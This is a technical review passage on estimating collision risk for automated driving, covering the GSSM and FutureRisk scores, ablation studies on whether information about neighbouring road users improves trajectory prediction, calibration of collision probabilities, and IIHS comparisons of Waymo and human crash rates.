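GSSM's advantage is largest on the hardest events. Up to 90% recall, it raises only slightly fewer false alarms than Anticipated Collision Time. Catching the last tenth of events adds a great many false alarms for every measure, but the increase is smallest for GSSM. This is impressive for a network trained on German lane changes and tested on American near-crashes, most of them rear-end.

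The reported precision and false alarm figures imply that between a third and a half of the test cases were dangerous, so even a random score would have an area under the precision-recall curve of roughly 0.4. On a road where one encounter in a thousand is dangerous, an alarm set to catch 85% of dangerous events would be correct less than 1% of the time it sounded. A car that met one new vehicle a minute would raise a false alarm about every ten minutes.

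The warning time runs from the last moment the score crossed the alarm threshold to the impact or, in a near-crash, to the closest approach. Each measure's median covers only the events it caught, at the threshold that worked best on the test events themselves. The middle half of GSSM's warnings came 1.8 to 3.5 seconds ahead. Two of the older measures warned slightly earlier at their own best thresholds but were less accurate. At equal accuracy, with F1 scores above 0.8, GSSM warned earlier.

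Jiao cites findings that drivers need 1 to 1.3 seconds to respond to an obstacle. GSSM gave at least 1.5 seconds of warning in 82% of the events it detected, compared with 86% for two-dimensional TTC.

### What history and surroundings added

To test whether more information helps, Jiao trained six versions of GSSM on the same safe driving from SHRP2. The simplest used only the current motion of the two road users. Adding weather, lighting, road surface and traffic density generally improved both accuracy and warning time. Adding the two road users' recent movements improved both further, warning time more than accuracy. Adding the ego vehicle's current acceleration barely helped, probably because the movement history already contained it and the reconstruction had blurred it.

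Jiao shows these gains only as bars in a chart, without numbers, so their exact size can't be compared with the 0.900. Subtracting 0.900 from another version's figure wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the network that scored 0.900 was trained on different roads.

The comparison also measures only the gain from including how two road users have been moving. It can't show how much accounting for their responses to each other, or to anyone else, improves prediction. Every version, including the simplest, takes the other road user's motion relative to the ego vehicle as input. A third vehicle affects the score only through the general traffic density, so if the car ahead is about to brake for a lorry, GSSM can't directly take the lorry into account. GSSM doesn't predict responses. Interaction affects the score indirectly, because the normal gaps GSSM learns from result from drivers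 adjusting to one another.

An analysis of the most important inputs gives some idea of why history helps. Movement over the last 1.5 seconds was among the top factors in dangerous crossing and turning encounters. The network relied more on movement as far back as 2.5 seconds to recognise safe ones. A driver who has been slowing steadily for 2.5 seconds is probably giving way, and the network couldn't detect that from the speed at a single moment.

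The breakdown by type of event is for the version with current motion, surroundings and history.

| Type of event | Events | GSSM's area under the precision-recall curve | Best older measure's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,787 | 0.858 | 0.911 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 611 | 0.771 | 0.698 |
| Crossing or turning | 93 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| Merging | 29 | 0.865 | 0.786 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 31 | 0.851 | 0.733 |

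Three of the four older measures beat GSSM on this figure for rear-end events, even though GSSM uses more inputs. This fits the point about distracted drivers, since assuming that nobody changes speed works well when a driver fails to brake. GSSM was still better when at least 90% recall was required, with 93% precision against 91% for two-dimensional TTC.

The last row shows that a high area can be misleading. The area is 0.851, but catching the last tenth of those events would mean a false alarm in 69% of safe encounters. With only 31 events, either figure could easily change in a larger sample.

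More training data helped only if it was the right kind. Adding German lane changes steadily improved detection of dangerous lane changes and merges. Adding recordings from urban junctions improved detection of crossing events at first, but results got worse once more than about a tenth of that dataset was added. Jiao suggests that training drifted away from the patterns in the SHRP2 data, and notes that crossing and turning events are a small share of the test. That can't be the whole explanation, because the part of the test where results got worse covered only crossing and turning events and events with pedestrians or cyclists. Perhaps the network learned from the junction recordings that close passes are normal, and so gave dangerous ones lower scores.

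### From a score to a probability

Jiao and colleagues describe their framework as a way to estimate the probability of a potential collision. The probability rises to 1 as the distance shrinks to zero and falls to 0 as the distance grows. In between, it depends on the level of extremeness $n$ that the user chooses. For example, if 99% of comparable encounters have more space, the probability is $0.99^n$, which is 90% for $n$ = 10, 37% for $n$ = 100 and 0.004% for $n$ = 1,000.

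Each of these probabilities is the chance that the present gap would be the smallest among $n$ comparable ones, not the chance that the two road users will hit each other. GSSM avoids choosing $n$ by fixing the probability at 50% and reporting $n$ instead. This makes sense for ranking encounters and setting an alarm, but a planning module can't weigh a score of 2.52 against a delay.

To calibrate the scores, researchers would also have to count the crashes and harmless encounters at each score and estimate how often such encounters end in a crash. With 110 crashes, that estimate would be uncertain at the highest scores, where it matters most. Good performance in the warning test doesn't show that the scores are calibrated, because it depends only on their order.

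Other methods aim to estimate crash probability directly. *PRISMA* (2023) uses recorded local traffic to estimate the chance of an event such as a crash in the near future, without assuming how drivers behave. Its worked example uses NGSIM motorway recordings of one car following another. Jiao didn't include PRISMA among the four older measures, although the 1,787 rear-end events would have suited it. Running PRISMA and GSSM on those events would at least show whether a measure built to output probabilities ranks danger as well as GSSM does.

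Mixed traffic poses a further difficulty because GSSM learned what is normal only from encounters between human road users, and its test events also come from cars driven by people. A self-driving car that reacts faster might be safe at a gap few humans would choose, but GSSM would give it a high risk score. That score may be partly justified, since the driver behind expects human spacing and may not cope with less. Jiao and colleagues expect driving software from different manufacturers to change how road users interact, making the learned gaps out of date. However, GSSM needs no crash labels, so developers could retrain it on ordinary driving in the new traffic instead of waiting for accidents.

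### FutureRisk and a second test of GSSM

In their paper on FutureRisk, Luo and colleagues test GSSM independently and propose a competing score. They ran the released GSSM network, without retraining, on 1,656 four-second clips from DeepAccident, a set of simulated drives in which the simulator records every collision. About a fifth of all DeepAccident clips contain a collision, so a random score would have an area of about 0.2 under the precision-recall curve. Its area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate would be 0.5.

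| Measure | Area, recall against false alarms | Area, precision against recall |
|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.490 |
| TTC projected from the present state | 0.685 | 0.425 |
| Patterns learned from TTC sequences | 0.662 | 0.452 |
| TTC read from the recorded paths | 0.646 | 0.350 |
| GSSM | 0.567 | 0.226 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0.529 | 0.199 |

On one simulated dataset, GSSM did little better than chance. Simulated drivers follow programmed rules and may not keep the distances human drivers do, in which case an unusual gap is a poor sign of danger. On Bench2Drive, the other simulated dataset, the same network did far better, with an area under the curve of recall against false alarms of 0.817, close to FutureRisk's 0.827. Bench2Drive has no collision records, so Luo and colleagues labelled a clip as a collision if the outlines of two vehicles overlapped. FutureRisk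 had been trained on a target built on the same overlap test, an advantage GSSM did not have. Because GSSM's results differed so much between the two simulated datasets, its score of 0.900 may not hold in other traffic.

The comparison with FutureRisk is also uneven. Luo and colleagues describe their measure as "a retrospective score, not an online predictor". It uses the recorded positions of all the vehicles over the whole four seconds, including any collision, whereas a measure that works from the present state has to predict that collision.

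A perfect reading of the recording would reach 1, so 0.793 is lower than one might expect. This is partly because checking for overlap frame by frame can miss a contact that the simulator registered. In one clip, the check found no overlap in any of 41 frames, although the simulator recorded a collision at the end. FutureRisk still gave that clip 0.478 at the moment of contact.

The learned parts of FutureRisk do seem to improve its crash predictions. With its physical formula for the time needed left unadjusted, the area under the curve of recall against false alarms was 0.731. Letting the network adjust that time and its spread raised the area to 0.764, and a final bounded correction raised it to 0.793. The network also learned when sharp braking or swerving occurs, so that it could grade drives that ended without a collision. Retraining without this signal raised the area to 0.821, but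 the score's correlation with how hard drivers had to brake or swerve in collision-free clips fell from 0.276 to 0.082. Even 0.276 is a modest correlation, and the simple safe-distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety reached 0.363.

In one collision clip, Luo and colleagues moved the ego vehicle's path sideways in 55 small steps, until at six metres it cleared the other vehicle by a wide margin. A TTC score jumped from 1 to 0 between two paths two centimetres apart. FutureRisk changed smoothly, as intended, but by only 0.19 over the six metres, so the path that caused the crash and the one that avoided it comfortably differed by less than a fifth of the scale.

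Luo and colleagues also used FutureRisk to rank four driving networks on 13 to 15 clips each. Its ranking differed from the collision-rate ranking for two of them. VAD collided less often than UniAD but had the higher average score, 0.423 against 0.382. They attribute this gap almost entirely to a single clip, in which UniAD collided and scored 0.962. VAD didn't collide within the clip's four seconds but scored 0.975, because it had come within 3.4 metres of another vehicle and was still closing at about 4 metres per second. But they removed the clip only from VAD's average, which lowers it to 0.383, almost level with UniAD's. Removing it from both averages leaves VAD at about 0.38 and UniAD at about 0.34, so the gap comes from the other clips.

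It is reasonable to score VAD's path in that clip as highly as a crash if neither driver would have reacted in the next second. But the surrounding vehicles in this comparison followed their recorded paths whatever the driving network did. A real driver might have braked or moved over, and no score calculated from such a replay can measure how much difference that would have made.

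## Experiments on whether information about other vehicles improves prediction

The direct way to test whether a model benefits from information about other vehicles is to remove that information and measure the effect on its predictions. Most of the comparisons so far didn't do this. Wu and colleagues compared AI2-Active Safety with a constant-speed forecast, which leaves out much more than the neighbouring vehicles, and Jiao's gain from added context came from the surroundings and the two road users' own recent movements. Westny and colleagues came closer by testing a network that received only the target vehicle's past. Other researchers have removed information about neighbours from models that predict the movements of pedestrians, basketball players and cars. In the early experiments, this information hardly mattered, but the later results are mixed.

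### Pedestrians at constant velocity

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested a constant velocity model, which needs no training and repeats a pedestrian's last measured step. The recordings came from two standard datasets, ETH and UCY, and show 1,950 people on university campuses and in pedestrian zones. Each model received 3.2 seconds of walking and predicted the next 4.8. The constant velocity model was off by 0.39 metres on average, compared with 0.44 for a neural network called RED and 0.45 for SR-LSTM, a network that passes information between neighbouring pedestrians.

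The networks could have performed worse for reasons unrelated to neighbours. In one of the five scenes, for instance, most people walked up and down the picture, but the networks had learned to expect them to walk across it, as most people did in the other four. Training RED on each person's steps instead of their positions in the picture cut its error from 0.79 to 0.44 metres, and randomly rotating the training paths as well cut it to 0.41.

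To isolate the effect of information about neighbours, Schöller and colleagues therefore trained RED and a simpler network three times each, changing only what the networks received about the 12 nearest people. The figures are average errors in metres.

| Information about neighbours | Simple network | RED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Their past 3.2 seconds | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Their true positions over the next 4.8 seconds | 0.44 | 0.44 |

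Adding the neighbours' past movements made the predictions worse, and even adding their exact future positions didn't help. In one case, the simple network received the future positions of people standing still and predicted a path straight into them.

The researchers conclude that interactions are either unpredictable or have little effect on most people's paths. Another possibility is that these networks used the information poorly. The past positions of 12 people add 192 numbers to an input that otherwise has about 16, and 1,950 pedestrians is a small sample for learning which of those numbers matter. Schöller and colleagues caution that interactions between vehicles may be much more predictable, because roads constrain where vehicles go.

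### Cutting the links between road users

The next experiment, in *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), included cars. It tested networks whose designers had presented them as interaction-aware, including Trajectron++ and PECNet. These networks represent neighbours as links in a graph, so the researchers could remove a neighbour from a trained network by cutting its link.

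They measured each input's contribution with a variant of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose a forecast is off by 4 metres when the network has neither the target's past nor its neighbour, 1 metre with the past alone, 3 metres with the neighbour alone and 0.8 metres with both. Adding the neighbour reduces the error by 1 metre if it is added first and by 0.2 metres if it is added after the past, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6 metres. The past's value, calculated the same way, is 2.6 metres, and the two values add up to the total reduction of 3.2 metres.

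This method credits a neighbour even for information that the target's own past also supplies, so a value near zero is strong evidence that a network does not use information about neighbours. Makansi and colleagues found values near zero on all three standard benchmarks: ETH and UCY combined, the Stanford Drone Dataset, and nuScenes, which contains over 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. A random road user inserted into the scene contributed about as much as the real neighbours.

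They then ran the same analysis on SportVU, which tracks professional basketball players. The table gives the average error of the best of several predicted paths. The units differ between datasets, so only the two figures within each cell can be compared with each other.

| Data | Trajectron++, with / without neighbours | Strengthened version, with / without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
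| Stanford Drone Dataset | 1.35 / 1.35 | 1.39 / 1.39 |
| nuScenes | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
| SportVU (basketball) | 4.86 / 6.62 | 4.78 / 7.49 |

Cutting the links raised the error on basketball by 36% for the original network and 57% for the strengthened one, but left it unchanged on nuScenes. The networks can therefore learn interactions, but training on the driving data did little to make them do so. *You Mostly Walk Alone* explains that a value near zero shows that a network doesn't use its neighbours, which could mean that the neighbours have no influence or that the network failed to learn it. Drivers do influence one another, so the result on driving data is probably due in part to the networks' failure to learn that influence.

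### Deleting vehicles from the scene

In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues deleted road users from recorded scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Five people looked at each scene and marked every road user that might influence the Waymo car. The researchers treated a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it. Only 13% of road users qualified, and they were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all road users.

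The main test deleted road users who had not affected the car's path, so a good forecaster's predictions shouldn't change. For the MultiPath++ network, the average error rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because decreases in some scenes largely offset increases in others. The error in each scene rose or fell by an average of 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original average error. Across the six versions tested, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%.

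The two results are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If the error rises from 0.2 to 0.5 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in another, the average doesn't change. Deleting the irrelevant road users improved the forecast in 43% of scenes. Most of the changes were small, but in some scenes the error changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by up to eight metres.

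This experiment shows that the networks used information about other vehicles, though often the wrong information. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that networks may learn accidental patterns, such as ones involving the number of cars in a distant car park, or may use other vehicles to work out where the road is. Some predictions broke the road rules when those vehicles were removed. Randomly deleting stationary vehicles during training reduced the average error of one MultiPath++ version from 0.900 to 0.819 metres.

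There is some evidence that the networks distinguished relevant road users from irrelevant ones. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres per scene, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones. However, the relevant ones were also closer, so a network that simply gave more weight to nearby vehicles would have produced a similar result. Deleting the relevant road users also improved the forecast in 43% of scenes. If the networks had correctly linked the car's braking or waiting to its cause, deleting that cause should nearly always have made the forecast worse.

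### A 2025 test on four driving datasets

*Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober, 2025) compares versions of one network that differ only in their rule for which road users affect one another. The network forecasts the scene jointly by multiplying conditional probabilities. If car A influences car B, it forecasts A first and then B given A's future. The independent version forecasts each road user with no links to the others.

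Some versions linked road users that were near each other, or those whose recorded paths crossed. Another rule linked two road users if their paths would have crossed had neither slowed down, which covers a pedestrian waiting at the kerb for a car to pass. In another version, the network inferred the links. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and true final positions, for the best of six forecasts of the whole scene.

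| Which road users the network links | Argoverse | INTERACTION | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 5.53 | 2.00 | 10.19 |
| Those the network chooses | 10.65 | 2.23 | 12.15 |
| Those near each other | 13.81 | 2.08 | 13.28 |
| Those whose paths cross | 5.48 | 2.28 | 9.80 |
| Those whose paths would have crossed | 5.44 | 2.06 | 9.74 |

On all three datasets, the network did worse when it chose its own links than when it had none. On Argoverse, the results with chosen links varied so much across the five training runs that some runs must have failed. The version with no links was the most accurate on INTERACTION, even though that dataset's scenes are crowded and drivers in them often respond to one another. The forecasts on INTERACTION covered only three seconds, which leaves little time for those responses to show.

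On nuScenes, the best rule cut the error by 4.4%. This gain is small but probably real, because it is large compared with the variation between training runs. It partly overturns the result for the same dataset in *You Mostly Walk Alone* and suggests that information about neighbours helps when the network has a sensible rule for which neighbours matter. No rule was best on every dataset. Reversing the direction of the links made little difference, as one would expect, since $p(A)\,p(B \mid A)$ and $p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$ are the same joint distribution.

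Newer pedestrian work also points towards a benefit. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026) reports clearly lower accuracy on ETH without its interaction module. The loss was greater for the average over all predicted paths than for the best path. That might explain part of the disagreement with the 2021 study, which measured distance errors only for the best path, since one of many guesses may be good by luck. On Argoverse, *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that links between vehicles helped more when they took account of where each vehicle seemed to be heading. But the interaction layers couldn't fully make up for a weaker representation of a vehicle's own motion.

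### Lane changes after a crash

Interaction is most likely to matter when drivers have to force their way into moving traffic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, filmed a busy merging section in Nanjing by drone on working-day mornings for a year. They recorded 50 crashes and 1,374 lane changes by drivers who had to get round the crashed vehicles. In 79.4% of these lane changes, at least one driver in the target lane refused to let the car in, compared with 21.7% of lane changes that drivers made by choice. The time to collision (TTC) fell below two seconds in 41% of the lane changes made to get round a crash.

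Their model first predicts whether the driver behind the gap will yield, then uses that prediction to forecast the lane changer's path. They compared it with the same model without the yielding module and with CS-LSTM, a 2018 network that arranges the neighbours' recent movements on a grid around the target vehicle. The first baseline uses a variational autoencoder, a network that generates varied paths from random numbers.

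None of the lane changes in the test set ended in a crash, so Chen and colleagues defined a false crash as any case where the predicted path of the lane changer intersects the path a surrounding vehicle actually took. For the two models that generate random paths, they drew 20 paths per case and counted a false crash if any of them intersected. The next table gives results for five-second forecasts.

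| Model | False crash rate | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| With the yielding module | 1.9% | 0.71 m |
| CS-LSTM | 3.1% | 0.80 m |
| Variational baseline | 5.1% | 0.84 m |

The full model had 20 chances per case to produce a false crash and CS-LSTM had only one, so the full model's lead over CS-LSTM is more impressive than it looks. But the test set has only about 412 lane changes. If the percentages refer to lane changes, they amount to about 8 false crashes against 13 and 21, and a gap of five could easily be due to chance.

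The larger problem is that a low false crash rate doesn't show that a model predicts crashes well. A model that always predicted a safe path would score 0% but miss every real crash. The rate measures something like specificity, and recall can't be measured without real crashes.

A model that samples possible futures should predict some crashes, even if none occurred in the test data. Suppose a crash really has one chance in a thousand in each of these situations. Twenty perfectly accurate samples would then include at least one crash in about 2% of cases, almost exactly the full model's rate. A test set of 412 lane changes without a crash can't rule out a risk that small, so some of the "false" crashes may accurately reflect the danger. The surrounding vehicles also can't react, because they follow their recorded paths, as in Luo and colleagues' ranking of driving networks.

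Chen and colleagues ran a second check that penalises errors in both directions. They counted how many lane changes fell into each range of TTC, both in the recordings and in the predictions, and their model's counts came closest to the recorded ones. This is better evidence, but the counts can match even if the model picked out the wrong lane changes.

Both baselines already receive the neighbours' past movements, so the comparison measures the value of explicitly predicting yielding, with the extra training labels that requires, rather than the value of having any information about neighbours. The gain seems real, since the module cut the average position error by 13% to 19% at every horizon from one to five seconds. The full model also beat CS-LSTM by 17% to 19% at five seconds at two other sites, one of them in another city.

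### CITF and the distance from the recorded path

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Minds on the Move*, report larger gains for a network called the Cognitive-Informed Transformer (CITF). It uses TTC-like measures between pairs of vehicles to estimate how safe each driver probably feels. It also estimates how each driver behaves from the vehicle's place in a graph of its neighbours. For forecasts of more than two seconds, the researchers report that CITF outperforms existing models by 12.0% on NGSIM, 28.2% on highD and 20.8% on MoCAD, which covers busy city streets and campus roads.

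These percentages are reductions in root mean square error, so they measure only how much closer the predictions came to the recorded path. The paper's own five-second results can be used as a check.

| Data | CITF | Best competitor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 2.82 m | 3.02 m | 7% |
| highD | 0.43 m | 0.62 m | 31% |
| MoCAD | 2.28 m | 2.88 m | 21% |

The MoCAD figure matches the one in the abstract. The NGSIM gain is smaller than the 12.0% reported there, apparently because Liao and colleagues left out the strongest competing model, HLTP++, when they calculated the improvement.

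CITF was also tested with its parts removed one at a time. Without the "interaction-aware" module, the error at five seconds rose by 16% on NGSIM and 28% on highD. But that module combines the outputs of the other modules, which already contain the vehicles' relative positions and the danger between them. The reduced version therefore still had the neighbours' data and lost only its best means of using it. None of the versions tested used only the target vehicle's own past motion.

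### Why a smaller error need not give a better collision probability

Even if modelling interaction produced the entire gain, the gain would be in the accuracy of predicted distances, which doesn't guarantee a more accurate collision probability. Suppose the gap to the car in front three seconds from now follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. The probability of a collision, meaning a gap below zero, is then 2.3%. Two hypothetical forecasters predict this gap.

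| | Truth | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 4 m | 4 m | 4.5 m |
| Stated standard deviation | 2 m | 1 m | 2.2 m |
| Root mean square error of the central forecast | | 2.00 m | 2.06 m |
| Collision probability | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Forecaster A has the lowest distance error, but its collision probability is about 700 times too low because it is overconfident. Distance error depends only on the central forecast, while collision probability depends on the tail of the forecast distribution.

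A path that nobody would drive can have a low error. Suppose a car is level with the ego vehicle in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, and is equally likely to stay there or move into the ego vehicle's lane. Forecasting either manoeuvre gives a root mean square error of 2.5 metres, while forecasting a path halfway between the lanes gives 1.75. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, they would scrape each other on the halfway path, so a risk calculation based on it would always predict a collision, although the true chance is 50%.

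CITF predicts several paths with probabilities, so it can avoid predicting a path halfway between two likely ones, but Liao and colleagues scored only the distances between predicted and actual positions. Mészáros and colleagues scored both distances and probabilities, and the two scores sometimes favoured different versions of a model. At one roundabout, the version that linked road users whose paths would have crossed had a final error of 13.4 metres, compared with 14.9 metres for the version that predicted each road user independently, but the independent version had a much better likelihood score.

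### Rare cases and what the researchers removed

Defenders of interaction-aware models reply that most recorded driving contains little interaction, so averaging over it hides the cases that matter. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose neighbours matter in 2% of moments, and accounting for them halves the error there from 2 metres to 1. If the error is 0.5 metres the rest of the time, the overall average falls from 0.53 to 0.51 metres, a gain of less than 4% that might well go undetected in a benchmark. The basketball result fits this explanation, as does *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024), in which one of a pedestrian model's two social features contributed most on basketball data.

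*Dual-View Interaction-Aware Lane Change Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Its network predicts whether a car will stay in its lane or move left or right. One module calculates the danger that surrounding vehicles pose, mainly from time to collision (TTC). Removing this module reduced overall performance by about 10% on NGSIM and highD. On 100 safety-critical lane changes that the researchers picked by hand from each test set, removing it reduced accuracy from 78% to 24% on NGSIM and from 74% to 19% on highD.

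A drop of 54 points on 100 cases changes the average over the whole NGSIM test set, about 2,025 cases, by less than three points, so the average can hide the effect, as the defenders say. However, the reduced version did worse than random guessing among the three options, which would be right about 33% of the time. The hand-picked cases must therefore be ones in which a car's movements mislead most models. Lu and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing them. If they chose cases that the other models got wrong, the comparison would favour their own model.

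The experiments also removed different things, so their results can't be compared directly. Schöller and colleagues retrained their network without neighbours, which measures how much neighbours add to its other inputs. That gain can be small even when interaction is strong, because a car stuck behind a slow lorry has already slowed down, so its own past motion partly reflects the lorry's effect. Makansi and colleagues cut links in a trained network, which measures how much that network relies on neighbours. This may exaggerate the neighbours' value, because the network then faces scenes unlike any in its training. The same effect may partly explain why Roelofs and colleagues found that forecasts changed more as they deleted more road users. It can't explain a result of zero, though, so the nuScenes finding still holds for the networks of 2021.

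Removing one module, as in the tests of CITF and the two lane-change models, leaves much of the information about neighbours in place. It also makes the network smaller, and in Lu's model it takes away a ready-made danger signal. Such tests can show that one way of using neighbours beats another, but not how a model would perform without any information about neighbours, which is the baseline that matters for a collision probability.

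*ILNet* (2025) reports its ablations separately for three kinds of scene with different amounts of interaction, which is better than one average. A fairer test for risk would pick scenes by a rule fixed in advance, such as a time to collision below two seconds, train the same network with and without data on neighbouring vehicles, and score the collision probabilities instead of the distances. This scoring needs recordings that include collisions, which are hard to get. Chen and colleagues filmed for a year at a site chosen for its many crashes and recorded 50, but none were among the lane changes on which they tested their model.

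## What the crash record of driverless cars can say about predicted probabilities

In principle, calibration is simple to test on the road. If a model gives each of 10,000 encounters a 1% chance of collision and nobody intervenes, about 100 should end in a collision. If the model were right, the count would fall between about 80 and 120 in 95% of such tests, so a count of 20 or 300 would show that it was wrong.

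But a vehicle that uses the model brakes or steers away when the estimate is high, and perhaps none of the 10,000 encounters ends in a collision. A perfect model whose warnings all prevented collisions would produce that record, and so would a model that exaggerated the danger a hundredfold. Turning off the interventions would show which model was accurate, but nobody could run that test on a public road.

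The alternative is to forecast the chance of a collision after allowing for the vehicle's own response. Because this forecast already includes the braking, real driving can test it. But the probability is then tiny, perhaps one in a million, so checking it takes a very large number of encounters.

### Imaginary paths and simulated crashes

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing paths that no car drives. *CoSel* (2026) describes a driving system that can combine a car's own detections with those of roadside sensors and with plans that other vehicles share. For 5,962 moments in two simulated towns, its developers laid out 15 constant-speed paths for the car and checked which would have hit another road user. The car never drives these paths, so it can't brake in response to a forecast and prevent the collision. The table gives results for the car's own detections combined with the roadside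 ones.

| Predicted risk | Share of paths that hit something |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 |

The system overstates the risk in this range, so a planner with a limit of 0.3 accepts an actual risk of about 0.2. This is the safer error, but the system also understates the risk of some paths it rates at zero. With the car's own detections alone, 7.1% of those zero-risk paths hit something. Roadside detections cut this to 2.9%, and shared plans cut it further to 2.4%. These misses matter more than the overstatement, because a risk limit can't rule out a path with no predicted risk.

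The average gap between predicted and observed risk was between 0.07 and 0.08. This measure is informative for risks of 20% or 50%, but not for rare events. If one encounter in 10,000 ends in a collision, a model that always predicts zero has an average error of 0.0001. Because the recorded road users can't react, a correct interaction-aware forecast would also look too low in this test.

*MotoSafety* (2026) predicts collisions for riders of powered two-wheelers, and its probabilities closely matched the collision frequencies in simulated rides under time pressure. But hurried riders who can't be hurt presumably crash far more often than riders on real roads, so the probabilities would need rescaling before anyone used them on real roads.

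Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) report in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* that nobody had systematically compared predicted collision probabilities with collision rates while a planner was acting on the predictions. Several earlier studies had found far fewer collisions than the planner's stated limit allowed. Serfling and colleagues simulate a small wheeled robot travelling 36 metres down a corridor among pedestrians, and vary the accuracy of its stated uncertainty.

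They propose scoring the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none), and with log loss, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. The choice matters for very rare events. If one encounter in 10,000 ends in a collision, a model that always predicts a probability of zero has almost the same Brier score as one that correctly predicts one in 10,000, but the first model's log loss is infinite because it gave zero probability to a collision that happened.

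Overstating uncertainty can also be dangerous. Suppose the ego vehicle is about to reach another car, both are 1.8 metres wide, and the forecast puts the other car directly in its path. If the forecast's sideways standard deviation is 1 metre, the collision probability is 93%. If it is 10 metres, the probability falls to 14%, because most of the possible positions are then too far to the side for the cars to collide. Serfling and colleagues call this probability dilution, and it can put the collision probability for a real threat below a planner's alarm threshold.

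### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car drives 3 million miles without a collision. If its true rate is $r$ collisions per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5% when $rn$ is about 3. So the record shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one per million miles. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at $3/n$ after $n$ trials without one.

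The same arithmetic applies to a model's probabilities. If a model gives one type of encounter a collision probability of one in 100,000, then 300,000 such encounters without a collision show that the true figure is probably no higher, but it could still be a hundred times lower. Measuring it to within about 20% would take around 100 collisions, or 10 million encounters at the predicted rate.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They expected this to take test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. That timescale is out of date, since Waymo's cars drove 40 million miles without a human driver in 2024 alone, but the statistical argument for needing so many miles still holds.

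The rule also assumes that every mile tests the same car under the same conditions. Developers change the software and send cars to new places, so old miles may be weak evidence about the present system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, agrees with the safety researcher Phil Koopman that this assumption is normally wrong. Its writer still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic. The writer prefers to ask how much the miles add to the confidence engineers had before the car went on the road.

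### Sixty-four crashes in fifty million miles

The best independent evidence on driverless cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower.

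Driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because their crashes are reported differently. Until 2025, companies had to tell the American road safety regulator about almost any contact, while over half of human drivers' crashes never reach the police. The researchers reduced 1,692 company records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that weren't on public roads, weren't really crashes or happened while a person was driving. Three reviewers read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. If fewer than two agreed, all three discussed the case.

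They counted a "maybe" as a yes. That left 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo reported about 50 million miles of such driving. The figures for human drivers came from police records and federal traffic estimates, and cover about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

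The third column below applies the human rate to Waymo's mileage. The rear-end rows cover crashes between two vehicles.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Waymo car hits the vehicle in front | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
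| Side impact or angled | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 27 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. That estimate is based on two crashes, but even the smallest reduction in its uncertainty interval is large. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, though the interval for that estimate just includes no difference. The estimate for crashes with cyclists is so uncertain that it is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a serious problem.

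The overall result depends on how the researchers read the descriptions. They classed 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor to report. If they had counted all of them, Waymo's rate would have been 80% higher than the human rate. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had misjudged 139 of the 308, which seems unlikely. The company reports mention police involvement in 16% of all the incidents that the researchers classed as too minor. Adding that share of the 308 to Waymo's total would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

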